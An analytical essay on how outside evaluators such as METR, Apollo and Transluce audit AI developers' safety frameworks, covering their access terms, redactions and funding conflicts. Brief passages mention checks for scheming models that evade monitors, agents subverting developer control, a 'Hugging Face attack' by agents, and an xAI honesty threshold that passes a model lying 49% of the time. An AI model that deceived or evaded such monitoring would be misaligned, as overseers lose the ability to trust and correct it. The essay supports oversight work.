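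Listing the published frameworks can show, without any audit, which companies have broken a promise to publish one. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the published frameworks, names six of these companies that had not published one, including the French company Mistral.

### What twelve developers have promised

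METR looks for nine features. All twelve frameworks explain how the developer will update them. The other eight features are below.

| Feature | Frameworks with it | How they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Most describe a dangerous ability in words, but xAI sets scores on tests |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Google DeepMind recommends a security level for most thresholds; Meta promises protection as far as is "commercially practicable" |
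| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 | G42's strictest level must resist state-backed attackers; Naver asks for safeguards that have "proven effective" |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Amazon won't deploy a model above its threshold without adequate safeguards; Naver thinks such cases may exist "in theory" |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Microsoft will pause if it can't sufficiently reduce a risk; Nvidia mentions ways to pause "when necessary" |
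| Bringing out a model's full abilities | 7 | Microsoft includes further training; Google DeepMind mentions "appropriate scaffolding", meaning software and tools around the model |
| Timing of tests | 9 | Naver aims for every three months; Microsoft checks at least every six |
| Accountability | 12 | Anthropic plans a yearly outside review; OpenAI leaves final decisions to its chief executive or a delegate |

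Developers may also measure the same danger against different baselines. OpenAI and Amazon both have thresholds for models that help non-experts make biological weapons. OpenAI compares that help with the tools available in 2021, whereas Amazon compares it with public research and existing tools, such as internet search. If "existing tools" includes other companies' chatbots, Amazon's threshold becomes harder to reach as those chatbots improve, even as the danger to the public grows. Someone who read only Amazon's framework could easily miss this.

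### One promise from three developers

Counting the frameworks that include a commitment can hide large differences in how they word it. For example, METR counts Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the eight developers with conditions for halting development, but the wording it quotes for each is very different.

Anthropic's "ASL-3" security standard is meant to stop most attackers from stealing a model's weights. Anthropic promised that if a model needed this standard and the company couldn't yet meet it, the company would not train anything equally or more capable until it could. An auditor could find out when Anthropic decided the model needed the standard, when it met the standard, and what it trained in between. The auditor would probably need an evaluator's help to judge whether a half-trained model was already as capable as the one that needed the standard.

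OpenAI promised to halt development at "Critical", the higher of its two thresholds, until it had "specified" safeguards that would be good enough. Specifying safeguards is easier than building them, but another passage requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development. An auditor would need to ask OpenAI how the two passages fit together. The chief executive or a delegate can also accept any remaining risk. An auditor could confirm that the right person had accepted it, but couldn't call an unwise decision a breach.

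Google DeepMind said it would consider a model acceptable for further development if, for example, it judged that its safeguards had reduced the risk to an appropriate level and that its security was adequate. It did not say that it would stop development. Security could count as adequate if it matched that of other models with similar abilities, so bad protection might be enough if every developer protected its models badly. An auditor would find it very hard to show that Google DeepMind had broken this promise.

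An auditor can use a comparison like this to decide which records to request and which definitions to agree on before the review begins. The comparison also goes out of date quickly. METR's December edition quotes a framework that Anthropic replaced eleven weeks after the edition came out.

### Scoring the frameworks

SaferAI, a French nonprofit founded by Siméon Campos, scores developers' safety frameworks. Its first ratings came out in October 2024, and Chow (2024) reported in TIME that Elon Musk's xAI did worst. SaferAI originally considered all kinds of public documents but now considers only frameworks, partly because the old method could favour large companies that publish more.

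In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the same twelve frameworks for SaferAI against 65 criteria. The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. The researchers expected low scores because the criteria come from established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0% to 100%, giving more credit for "we will" than for "we may consider".

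The median score was 18%. Anthropic came first with 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, came last with 8%. A company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would score 51%, so even the leaders could improve a lot by copying other companies.

These scores are a useful check on METR's counts. METR found some form of accountability in all twelve frameworks, but Stelling and colleagues scored seven of them 0% on involving internal auditors. Only Anthropic had anything like an executive in charge of risk.

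The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers much more than frameworks. The July 2026 edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators, including safety research, whistleblower protection and harm that products have already caused. Seven outside experts award the grades, each within their own areas of expertise, and each decides how much weight to give the indicators. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+.

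The four indicators on safety frameworks follow SaferAI's scheme and draw on its evidence, though the experts do their own grading. Agreement between the experts' grades and SaferAI's is therefore weaker confirmation than it looks. Here are the five companies that have a published framework and appear in both assessments.

| Developer | SaferAI's score | Index grade for frameworks |
|---|---|---|
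| Anthropic | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| xAI | 16% | D |

The two groups of evaluators ranked Meta and Google DeepMind in opposite order. Stelling and colleagues preferred Meta's framework because it explained in more detail how harm might occur and how the company would monitor released models. They thought Google relied too much on phrases like "if deemed necessary". The Index's experts liked Google's security levels and criticised Meta for not disclosing its thresholds. The two groups also worked at different times. The Index used evidence up to 3 June 2026, while SaferAI's scores in the table predate Anthropic's February rewrite. SaferAI updated its ratings again in July.

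Knowing only that a company got a D wouldn't help an auditor much. The Index gave two Chinese companies, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai, a D- for frameworks partly because they have safety teams, but neither has ever published a framework, so an auditor would have nothing to audit them against.

### A weak promise is easy to keep

A framework is *adequate* if following it would keep the risk acceptably low. Evaluators can learn a lot about a framework's adequacy by comparing it with others, but very little about whether the company complies with it.

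xAI's framework contains a rule about honesty. The company uses MASK, a test of whether a model will lie under pressure, and considers a model acceptable to deploy if it lies less than half the time. This is an admirably clear rule, and an auditor could check it by looking at one number. But a model that lied 49% of the time would pass. Anthropic, by contrast, had to report a failure in 2024 because it finished some tests three days late. Someone who looked only at compliance might conclude that a company whose model lies 49% of the time is more responsible than one that missed a deadline by three days.

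Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their method has a similar weakness. They score whether a framework contains a commitment, so a company could score well by setting thresholds that are far too high or by promising to hire an incompetent auditor. They also don't check whether companies keep their commitments. xAI released Grok 4 without publishing a model card, a document describing the model and its test results, although it had committed in its framework to sharing results. Outsiders noticed because the model card should have been public, but they would be much less likely to notice a missing internal approval.

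Evaluators can't always tell from a public release whether a developer followed its framework. In February 2026 Google released an upgrade to Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model. The upgraded mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google's framework requires a new risk assessment after a "material increase in performance". According to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a Google spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro. A jump that large looks material to outside readers, but they can't tell what Google tested internally, and no independent body settles such disputes before a release.

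Companies have a reason to promise less when the law punishes them for breaking their own frameworks. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, and Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear. A company's lawyers could reasonably advise it to replace "we will" with "we may". If auditors then published only a pass or a fail, the company would look better after weakening its framework.

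### What a comparison adds to an audit

Other companies' frameworks can help an auditor ask specific, answerable questions about a vague promise. In the Deep Think case, the auditor could point out that Naver tests again when performance has increased sixfold, and that Anthropic's 2025 framework called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with better methods. The auditor couldn't fail Google for missing Naver's standard, but could ask Google to choose its own number before the next review and use these examples to show that the request is practical.

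Comparison also gives auditors a benchmark for adequacy. If a company has no internal audit, an auditor can report that some of its competitors do. The benchmark works best for governance, where a company that copied the best existing practices would score 75% and the median score is 20%. It works badly for risk analysis, where copying the best practices would earn only 28%. A company can lead the industry in an area and still do poorly at it, so an auditor also needs standards from outside AI.

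An outside standard matters even more when companies all weaken their promises together, because an auditor who compared them only with one another would miss the decline. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement.

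Comparing successive versions of one framework reveals changes that a compliance review could overlook. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded those for hacking. The final framework, published in August, no longer contained the thresholds, so an auditor working only from that version would have found no breach.

Keeping track of versions is a substantial job. Anthropic issued five versions of its framework between 24 February and 8 July 2026, so an auditor reviewing its conduct this year would have to apply at least six, including the one in force in January, and match each decision to the version in force that day.

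A weaker commitment isn't always a worse one. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the February rewrite from the research organisation GovAI, says that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments a company won't follow. It also warns that other companies might use the rewrite as an excuse. Both points are reasonable, and an auditor could help separate honest revisions from convenient ones by asking for the internal discussion that preceded a change.

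### Can METR judge frameworks it helped to design?

METR helped invent safety frameworks, has written examples of them, and offers to talk to developers that are considering their own. This gives METR a good understanding of what each part of a framework is for, but it also means METR could end up auditing frameworks it helped shape.

The problem is greater when a reviewer judges whether a rule is adequate than when they check whether a company complied with it. Whether a company ran a test by a certain date doesn't depend on who suggested the deadline, although a reviewer who helped write the rule might read it as they intended it rather than as the company published it. On adequacy, the Index's experts criticised Anthropic for making its commitment to pause depend on what competitors do. The escape clause in METR's 2023 proposal covered much the same situation, though with strict conditions,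 so METR would partly be judging its own idea if it had to decide whether Anthropic's new approach was adequate.

SaferAI has the same conflict of interest on a smaller scale. It helped G42 write its framework, then ranked that framework third of twelve, with a score of 24%. Its researchers disclose that they helped and publish the quotations and reasoning behind every score, so readers can check the scores themselves. METR could do the same, but disclosure doesn't remove the conflict.

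METR has largely avoided the problem so far by not ranking frameworks, just as it avoided ranking companies in its *Frontier Risk Report*. *Published company policies*, METR's current index, says that listing a policy isn't an endorsement and that METR hopes to encourage comparison and critique. Quoting the frameworks lets readers form their own view, and the disagreement over Meta and Google DeepMind shows how much a ranking can depend on the judges' priorities. The disadvantage is that METR's table gives Nvidia's promise to pause "when necessary" the same weight as Microsoft's much firmer one.

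An auditor has to go beyond describing a framework and say whether the company complied with it. METR could judge compliance with a framework it had helped to write, provided it disclosed its role and agreed in advance what each commitment meant. A reviewer who did not help write the framework should judge whether it is adequate.

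## How far do evaluators depend on developers for access?

An evaluator can compare published frameworks without a developer's permission, but checking whether a developer follows its framework requires internal records, unreleased models and conversations with staff. So far, evaluators get these only if the developer agrees. The developer also decides how much to share and can change its mind during the evaluation. This dependence is the evaluators' weakest point as auditors, because a company that is breaking its promises has the most to gain by keeping them out.

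METR's list of its own evaluations shows how much evaluators depend on developers' goodwill. The only evaluations it did without the developer's involvement were of DeepSeek and Qwen models, whose weights anyone can download. METR could run these models without permission, but it couldn't learn from the weights how the companies had tested or supervised them.

Developers that did cooperate used to give evaluators mainly the models themselves. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said it had given outside testers, including METR and Apollo, early versions of o3 and the versions it was considering for release. It reported their findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", which left OpenAI to decide what was relevant.

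### What METR conceded to get four companies to take part

For its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR asked for much more than that and was unusually frank about what it gave in return. Until a company approved the use of its private information in the report, it could leave the pilot without METR telling anyone. METR wrote each company a private report before asking for that approval, so a company could apparently have read METR's findings about itself and then withdrawn.

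Readers therefore know that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI finished the pilot, but not whether a fifth company started it and left. METR doesn't suggest that one did. Still, if companies with bad results tend to leave, a report on the ones that remain will make the industry look safer than it is, even if every sentence in it is true.

The companies could also redact or anonymise any private information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only where it considered it highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it acknowledges was a subjective call. Some of the redactions it did not mention removed interesting details that supported its main claims. METR says its need for strong working relationships with companies affected its decisions, including how readily it objected to redactions.

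METR left out some unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. That is a fairly mild concession in a report about the overall risk from rogue agents, but it would be bad practice in a compliance review. Anthropic's three-day delay in finishing its evaluations made almost no difference to the risk, but it was still a breach. An auditor has to report small breaches even when they are embarrassing and change nothing else in the report.

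METR's decision to avoid comparisons between companies matters less for auditing, since an auditor measures each company against its own framework.

METR did win an important concession from the companies, which had no right to approve the final report. Some of METR's earlier agreements had required it to submit reports for approval. This time the companies received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. METR stands by its conclusions, but says the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". It probably couldn't have been, because nobody had run an exercise like this before and a company that disliked the terms could have refused to take part.

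### The September pledges

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a more permanent arrangement in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Every leading AI company would host *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. They would verify that the company was keeping to its safety practices and commitments, a job very close to a compliance review. They would also report incidents and help assess both the company's finished models and how it trains them (key passage quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*).

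Amodei committed Anthropic to the idea without waiting for anyone else. On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving such access to a team from METR. It was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face (Anthropic, 2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six members of the METR team received company equipment and workspace.

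The Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) gives more of the terms. METR's staff can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its employees to tell METR's staff what they would tell a colleague working on the same risks. METR will publish its own assessments of the company's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic can't veto them.

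Anthropic made a real change when it gave up its veto. It still had the power to block the review METR published five days after the announcement, which covered the August risk report's section on misalignment. Jurkovic and colleagues explain that they had begun the review before the announcement and didn't have the new level of access.

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's description of each agreement. OpenAI gives the access it thinks each assessment needs, which can include source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with its researchers.

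METR's first task is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. METR can sample versions of the model saved during the run, transcripts of what the model did, and records from OpenAI's monitors. Within those limits it sets its own priorities, and it will look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. METR and OpenAI have only a preliminary agreement on a further assessment, which would cover the monitors themselves.

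Goodfire will study the inner workings of models to help OpenAI monitor and debug its training. It will publish some of what it learns, but the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work could make the models safer, but outsiders will probably learn little from it about whether OpenAI keeps its promises.

### What the contracts allow

The terms of the other three arrangements differ most in what the evaluators may see and what they may say afterwards.

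| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six | Six | Team members whom OpenAI must approve |
| Duration | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Systems seen | Internal tools, roughly as Anthropic's own risk teams use them | At first, selected models and training checkpoints, training data and records, monitoring systems | A handful of models, at least one of them internal; selected alignment tests; transcripts; safety documents |
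| Redaction rights | Narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Confidential information, including evidence for conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Power to block publication | None | OpenAI can block what employees say by refusing to confirm it, unless Apollo can establish it independently | OpenAI can block all results on internal-only models |
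| Right to disclose limits | METR may describe redactions and say whether they were justified | Apollo may explain redactions, refusals to confirm and questions it couldn't assess | Transluce may report which requests OpenAI declined and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

On paper, METR has the best terms at Anthropic, but its most important assessment of the company so far was published under worse terms. METR says Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this November assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

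The narrower categories that Anthropic announced in October might still allow quite large redactions. They include details of a model's architecture, which could help other developers go faster. Anthropic made the November redactions for that reason. The next few reports should show how much evidence METR can publish under the new terms.

OpenAI's restriction on Transluce is more worrying because most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on an internal-only research model. If Transluce found a serious problem in a model like that, it couldn't publish the result. It would have to rely on the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive Transluce's findings in full. The committee might well act on them, but the public couldn't judge whether action was needed.

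Under an unusual rule in its agreement, Apollo can't publish what it learns from interviewing employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it in some other way. A check of this kind is reasonable, since employees misremember things and repeat rumours. But an interview might be the only evidence that the manager in the earlier example approved a release without reading the test results, because the approval email would look normal. If OpenAI declined to confirm the employee's account, Apollo could report the refusal but not what the employee had said.

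### Does OpenAI's access match its pledge?

Mowshowitz welcomes the OpenAI agreements but says they don't meet Altman's commitment to employee-level access. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord. Mowshowitz thinks that is plausible, but notes that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's commitment, which was earlier and much stronger.

Evaluators themselves say that developers limit their access. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to that of an employee. It can ask for more during the work, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Apollo had said that the terms of its pilot fell short of its own standards for a credible embedded evaluation. On 4 December EconoTimes reported that Apollo considered OpenAI's limits too narrow. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training".

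OpenAI says the pilot gives Apollo models, training records, monitoring information, computing resources and help from staff. That is far more than outside testers used to get. OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase. Transluce expects a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, but it and OpenAI haven't settled the details.

Auditors also agree on what they will examine, so a limited scope isn't necessarily a flaw. But Apollo is supposed to test very general claims, such as that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' control. One bad example from any part of any model's training would disprove that claim. If Apollo looks at one part of one model's training and finds nothing, the claim could still be false elsewhere. Researchers at a group called Nightingale made a similar criticism, saying that Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive result.

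Apollo Research signed despite having warned in September that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies gave their findings little weight. Refusing would have let Apollo keep to its standards, but it would have learned nothing about OpenAI's training and would have had less experience to draw on in its next negotiation. By signing, it risked lending its name to a weak exercise.

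The best argument for accepting the pilot was that OpenAI agreed to let Apollo Research explain publicly its working conditions and how they limited its findings. Apollo calls these "meta-transparency" rights and considers them essential to the pilot. It has already used them to complain about the pilot's scope, and those complaints reached the press less than three weeks after it announced the pilot. Anyone who later reads a reassuring conclusion can therefore find out how little of OpenAI it covers.

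### The dismissed researchers

A contract can permit evaluators to talk to employees, but the employees also have to feel safe talking. On 1 October, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. The company said they had violated its rules for handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). They had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

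In an open letter on 8 October, the three researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, denied mishandling anything. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) reports that they addressed the letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, including the committee that will receive Transluce's unredacted findings. They wrote that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak and operate" in ways that were once integral to working there. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that they also accused the company of putting its corporate interests before safety.

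OpenAI replied the next day that the researchers had committed a "significant breach of trust". It said it had investigated before dismissing them, and that its decision was unrelated to their raising safety concerns.

Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what the rules allowed. OpenAI is entitled to protect confidential information, and an evaluator should want it to, since a leak could help someone steal a model. But even if OpenAI was right to dismiss the researchers, they could be right about the effect on their colleagues. Employees who don't know exactly what they're allowed to share will probably share much less than the rules permit, and may tell an evaluator only what is already in the official documents.

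Embedding evaluators could make employees more willing to share information if companies state clearly what employees may say. Anthropic told its employees to treat METR's staff like colleagues, so they have a good answer if a manager later asks why they shared something. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo also provides for conversations with researchers, but OpenAI must confirm what the researchers say before Apollo can publish it, which could discourage them from speaking. If only a few people knew about a problem, the request for confirmation might reveal who had mentioned it.

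### The terms that evaluators have asked for

On 18 September, Anthropic said in its announcement about Accenture that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it (Anthropic, 2026). The same day, more than 100 people signed an open letter proposing such standards, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories came from universities and many evaluation organisations, including METR, Transluce and SecureBio, and all signed in a personal capacity.

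The letter sets five conditions. Evaluators should be meaningfully independent and have full editorial control. Companies should use several organisations with different expertise. Evaluators should be able to publish their findings and evidence and speak freely to the company's board. They should be protected from retaliation. They should also have access equivalent to that of the company's highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

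Anthropic comes fairly close to what the Forum wants on access, since it models METR's tools on those of its own risk teams. OpenAI clearly falls short, as two of its four evaluators have said. OpenAI does better on using several organisations, because Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce have quite different skills. The Forum also wants companies to encourage evaluators to explain where they disagree with one another, which could be very informative with four of them at the same company.

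OpenAI's terms for publication are also weaker than the Forum wants. Under the letter, a company would have only a limited time to request redactions, and could request them only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove other non-public information, and can stop it from publishing anything about internal-only models. Transluce does have the direct access to the board that the Forum asks for. It can take a dispute over access or redactions to the Safety and Security Committee, either directly or after going to OpenAI's executives.

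Protection from retaliation seems to be the condition that companies have done the least to meet. The Forum wants safeguards against vindictive lawsuits, and funding that continues even if a company hates the results. Transluce's published terms include a way to appeal but mention neither of these. A company can also punish an evaluator without suing, most obviously by not inviting it back when the pilot ends.

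METR published its own principles on 14 October. Under its approach to transparency, METR may tell readers whether a company used its redaction rights and whether any of METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. Both of METR's November reports on Anthropic open with such a statement, and its review of the risk report says it describes every redaction important to its conclusions.

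These principles are easier for a company to accept than the Forum's. METR could follow them in November even though Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public. Readers learned that important evidence was missing, which should make them more cautious, but they couldn't examine it. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, but nobody outside Anthropic could repeat METR's November assessment from the published material.

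### What a legal right of access would add

Gyges argues that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic, partly because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks. The daily work may be similar, but bank examiners represent a government and the bank can't remove them, whereas METR's six staff need Anthropic's permission to stay.

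The Illinois law comes closer to the banking model, because from 2028 it will entitle auditors to everything reasonably necessary for the audit. Such a right would have changed several cases in which METR had to accept the access it was offered.

When Anthropic dropped METR's check on how Anthropic divided its computing power, METR could only tell its readers that this had happened. An Illinois auditor could insist on finishing the check if the company had made a commitment about dividing its computing power. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR had to show OpenAI how many transcripts were missing before the company agreed to collect the rest. An auditor could have demanded the missing transcripts from the start and asked who approved the restart on 7 July.

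A company covered by the law also couldn't withdraw quietly, as it could have from METR's pilot, because skipping the audit is a violation. But for the smallest company the law covers, the maximum fine for a first violation is only about 0.2% of annual revenue. A company with something to hide might prefer to pay that, although the publicity would probably hurt it more than the fine.

Perhaps the largest effect of a legal right to the records would be on how the auditor behaves. METR chose which redactions to dispute partly because it needed the companies to keep cooperating. An auditor with a legal right can annoy a company and still get the records.

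The law wouldn't give an auditor everything that METR has at Anthropic. Lawyers could argue for months about what is "reasonably necessary", and the company could still restrict note-taking and redact the published report. A visiting auditor may also never hear what METR's staff learn by working alongside employees every day. An auditor can't demand a record without knowing it exists, so the best arrangement would combine an embedded evaluator's knowledge of the company with a legal right to follow it up.

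Even then, the auditor would depend on the developer to be rehired. Under the Illinois law, the company hires its own auditor every year, so it could respond to a harsh report by choosing a different auditor the next year.

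## Who pays the evaluators, and does it affect their judgement?

A developer that can replace its auditor every year can also cut off that auditor's income. METR handles this problem by refusing developers' money and relying mainly on donations. Apollo Research charges developers for its work but has rules to keep the fee from influencing the result.

### METR's donations and free tokens

METR's first large funding came through the Audacious Project, which is housed at the conference organisation TED. METR now lists more than a dozen supporters, including the Pew and Packard charities, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute). Some of its money comes from pooled funds, in which an intermediary collects many people's donations and decides who gets them. METR also earns a small part of its income by advising the European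 AI Office on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI.

METR's ban on money from frontier AI companies also covers gifts made by their employees or at the employees' direction, according to METR's *Why donate?*. METR used to be less strict. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, its founder was open to gifts from employees who weren't senior decision-makers, as long as these made up less than half of METR's funding. The stricter rule will matter more if Anthropic goes public, because many of its employees could then have a lot of money to give away.

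Donations let METR publish findings that a company dislikes without losing a fee, and study questions that no company would pay it to study.

The free tokens complicate this. METR describes them as "significant" and uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Some of this free access is hard to object to. It would be odd, for example, for OpenAI to charge METR for investigating the Hugging Face attack. But as elizabethbarnes acknowledged, several companies also gave METR free access for research when it wasn't evaluating anything. That is much closer to a donation, and METR would have to refuse the same amount in cash.

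Donors can have interests too. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, maps the ties between AI companies, charities and evaluators, and describes a pattern of billionaires investing in AI companies and also funding the charities that support evaluators. Bak-Coleman asks whether anyone would accept a similar arrangement in the oil or tobacco industry. In its conflict policy, METR sets a good test for its staff, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew every detail of their conflicts would have "materially less trust in the assessment". Bak-Coleman applies this test to the donors as well.

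A list of donors' names only partly answers the question, since readers would also need to know how much each donor gives and which AI shares they own. However, it isn't obvious how such shares would affect METR's judgement. A donor with a stake in Anthropic had no clear reason to want a milder report. METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast alarmed people who worry about AI, but it may have delighted investors, and it came out just as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares.

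### Apollo's fees and products

Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says that Apollo generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market price and won't accept work if the pay depends on the outcome. Outside its evaluation contracts, Apollo won't take grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Anyone with a financial interest in one of these organisations has to stay out of its evaluation.

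Apollo argues that evaluation should become a thriving industry, modelled on larger and better-established ones, and that people in such an industry get paid fairly for their work. One advantage of fees is that they grow with the amount of work, whereas donors don't automatically give more when developers release more models. Another is that the company that creates a risk pays to have it examined. Apollo presents payment by clients as the approach for now, until the field has developed enough for other mechanisms to be promising, and doesn't claim that this arrangement is ideal.

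Apollo's rules protect its current evaluation better than its chance of being hired for the next one. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists an assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from July 2026, and in November Apollo began its pilot inside the same company. Even if no fee depended on the July result, OpenAI had some influence over Apollo because it could have chosen another evaluator in November. METR can also lose access if a developer doesn't invite it back, but a paid evaluator would lose income too.

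Apollo Research's products add a different problem, because the developers it evaluates could also become its customers. When Apollo became a public benefit corporation, it raised money from investors, led by the venture firm 50Y, to build up its product business. Philanthropy still supports its governance work and some of its research. Apollo said its first customers would be companies at the frontier of developing or using AI agents. Its published norms bar side grants and investments, but they don't rule out selling software subscriptions to the developers it evaluates.

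Apollo's product business gives it a reason to go easy on the customer, but it could also give it a reason to be harsh. Part of Apollo's work at OpenAI is to examine whether the company's monitoring can catch a scheming model, and Apollo sells a monitoring tool called Watcher. If Apollo reported that OpenAI's monitors were weak, OpenAI could reasonably wonder whether the report was a sales pitch. If OpenAI then bought Watcher, Apollo would be checking its own product the next time. Apollo also advertises Watcher at the top of the web page where it argues that developers need embedded evaluators. That isn't sinister, but it makes the two businesses harder to see as separate.

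METR and Apollo have stricter rules about investment than AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) points out that AEF-1 stops a developer from controlling its own evaluator but doesn't expressly stop a competitor from doing so. For example, Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI took Goodfire on as an embedded evaluator in November 2026. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, but wouldn't bar the work. There is no public evidence that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Still, American cardiology societies are stricter about this sort of tie. An expert who has a relationship with the maker of a competing drug can discuss a guideline but can't vote on the recommendations that the relationship affects.

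### The Gujarat experiment

The established industries that Apollo wants to learn from have never fully solved this problem. In nearly all of them, the audited company chooses and pays the auditor. Because companies can shop around for a lenient auditor, a reputation for leniency attracts business even without bribes. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, knew of no audit market that worked differently. They cite research on two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rates and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

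Duflo and colleagues tested an alternative with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state had required its more polluting factories to have an outside audit every year. The regulator certified the audit teams, limited each team to 15 plants a year, and could strike off auditors who filed false reports. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But the plants still chose and paid the auditors. They paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

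The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. For about half of them, chosen at random, the researchers changed the rules:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- They paid the auditor from a central pool, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year, which was enough to cover the work.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. The researchers call these visits *back-checks*.
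- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also back-checked some of the plants under the old rules to compare the two systems.

| Measure | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of particulates that were just under the legal limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
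| Back-check readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some firms audited plants under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the drop didn't come from attracting more honest firms.

The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations. J-PAL, the research network the economists belong to, puts the reduction at 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. This makes sense because the regulator saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for the worst offenders, so the other plants had less reason to care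 about an honest report.

Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, they couldn't tell how much each one contributed. Auditors' pollution readings rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers hadn't randomised the bonus. They also warned that auditors and back-checkers might begin to collude if the system ran for longer than two years.

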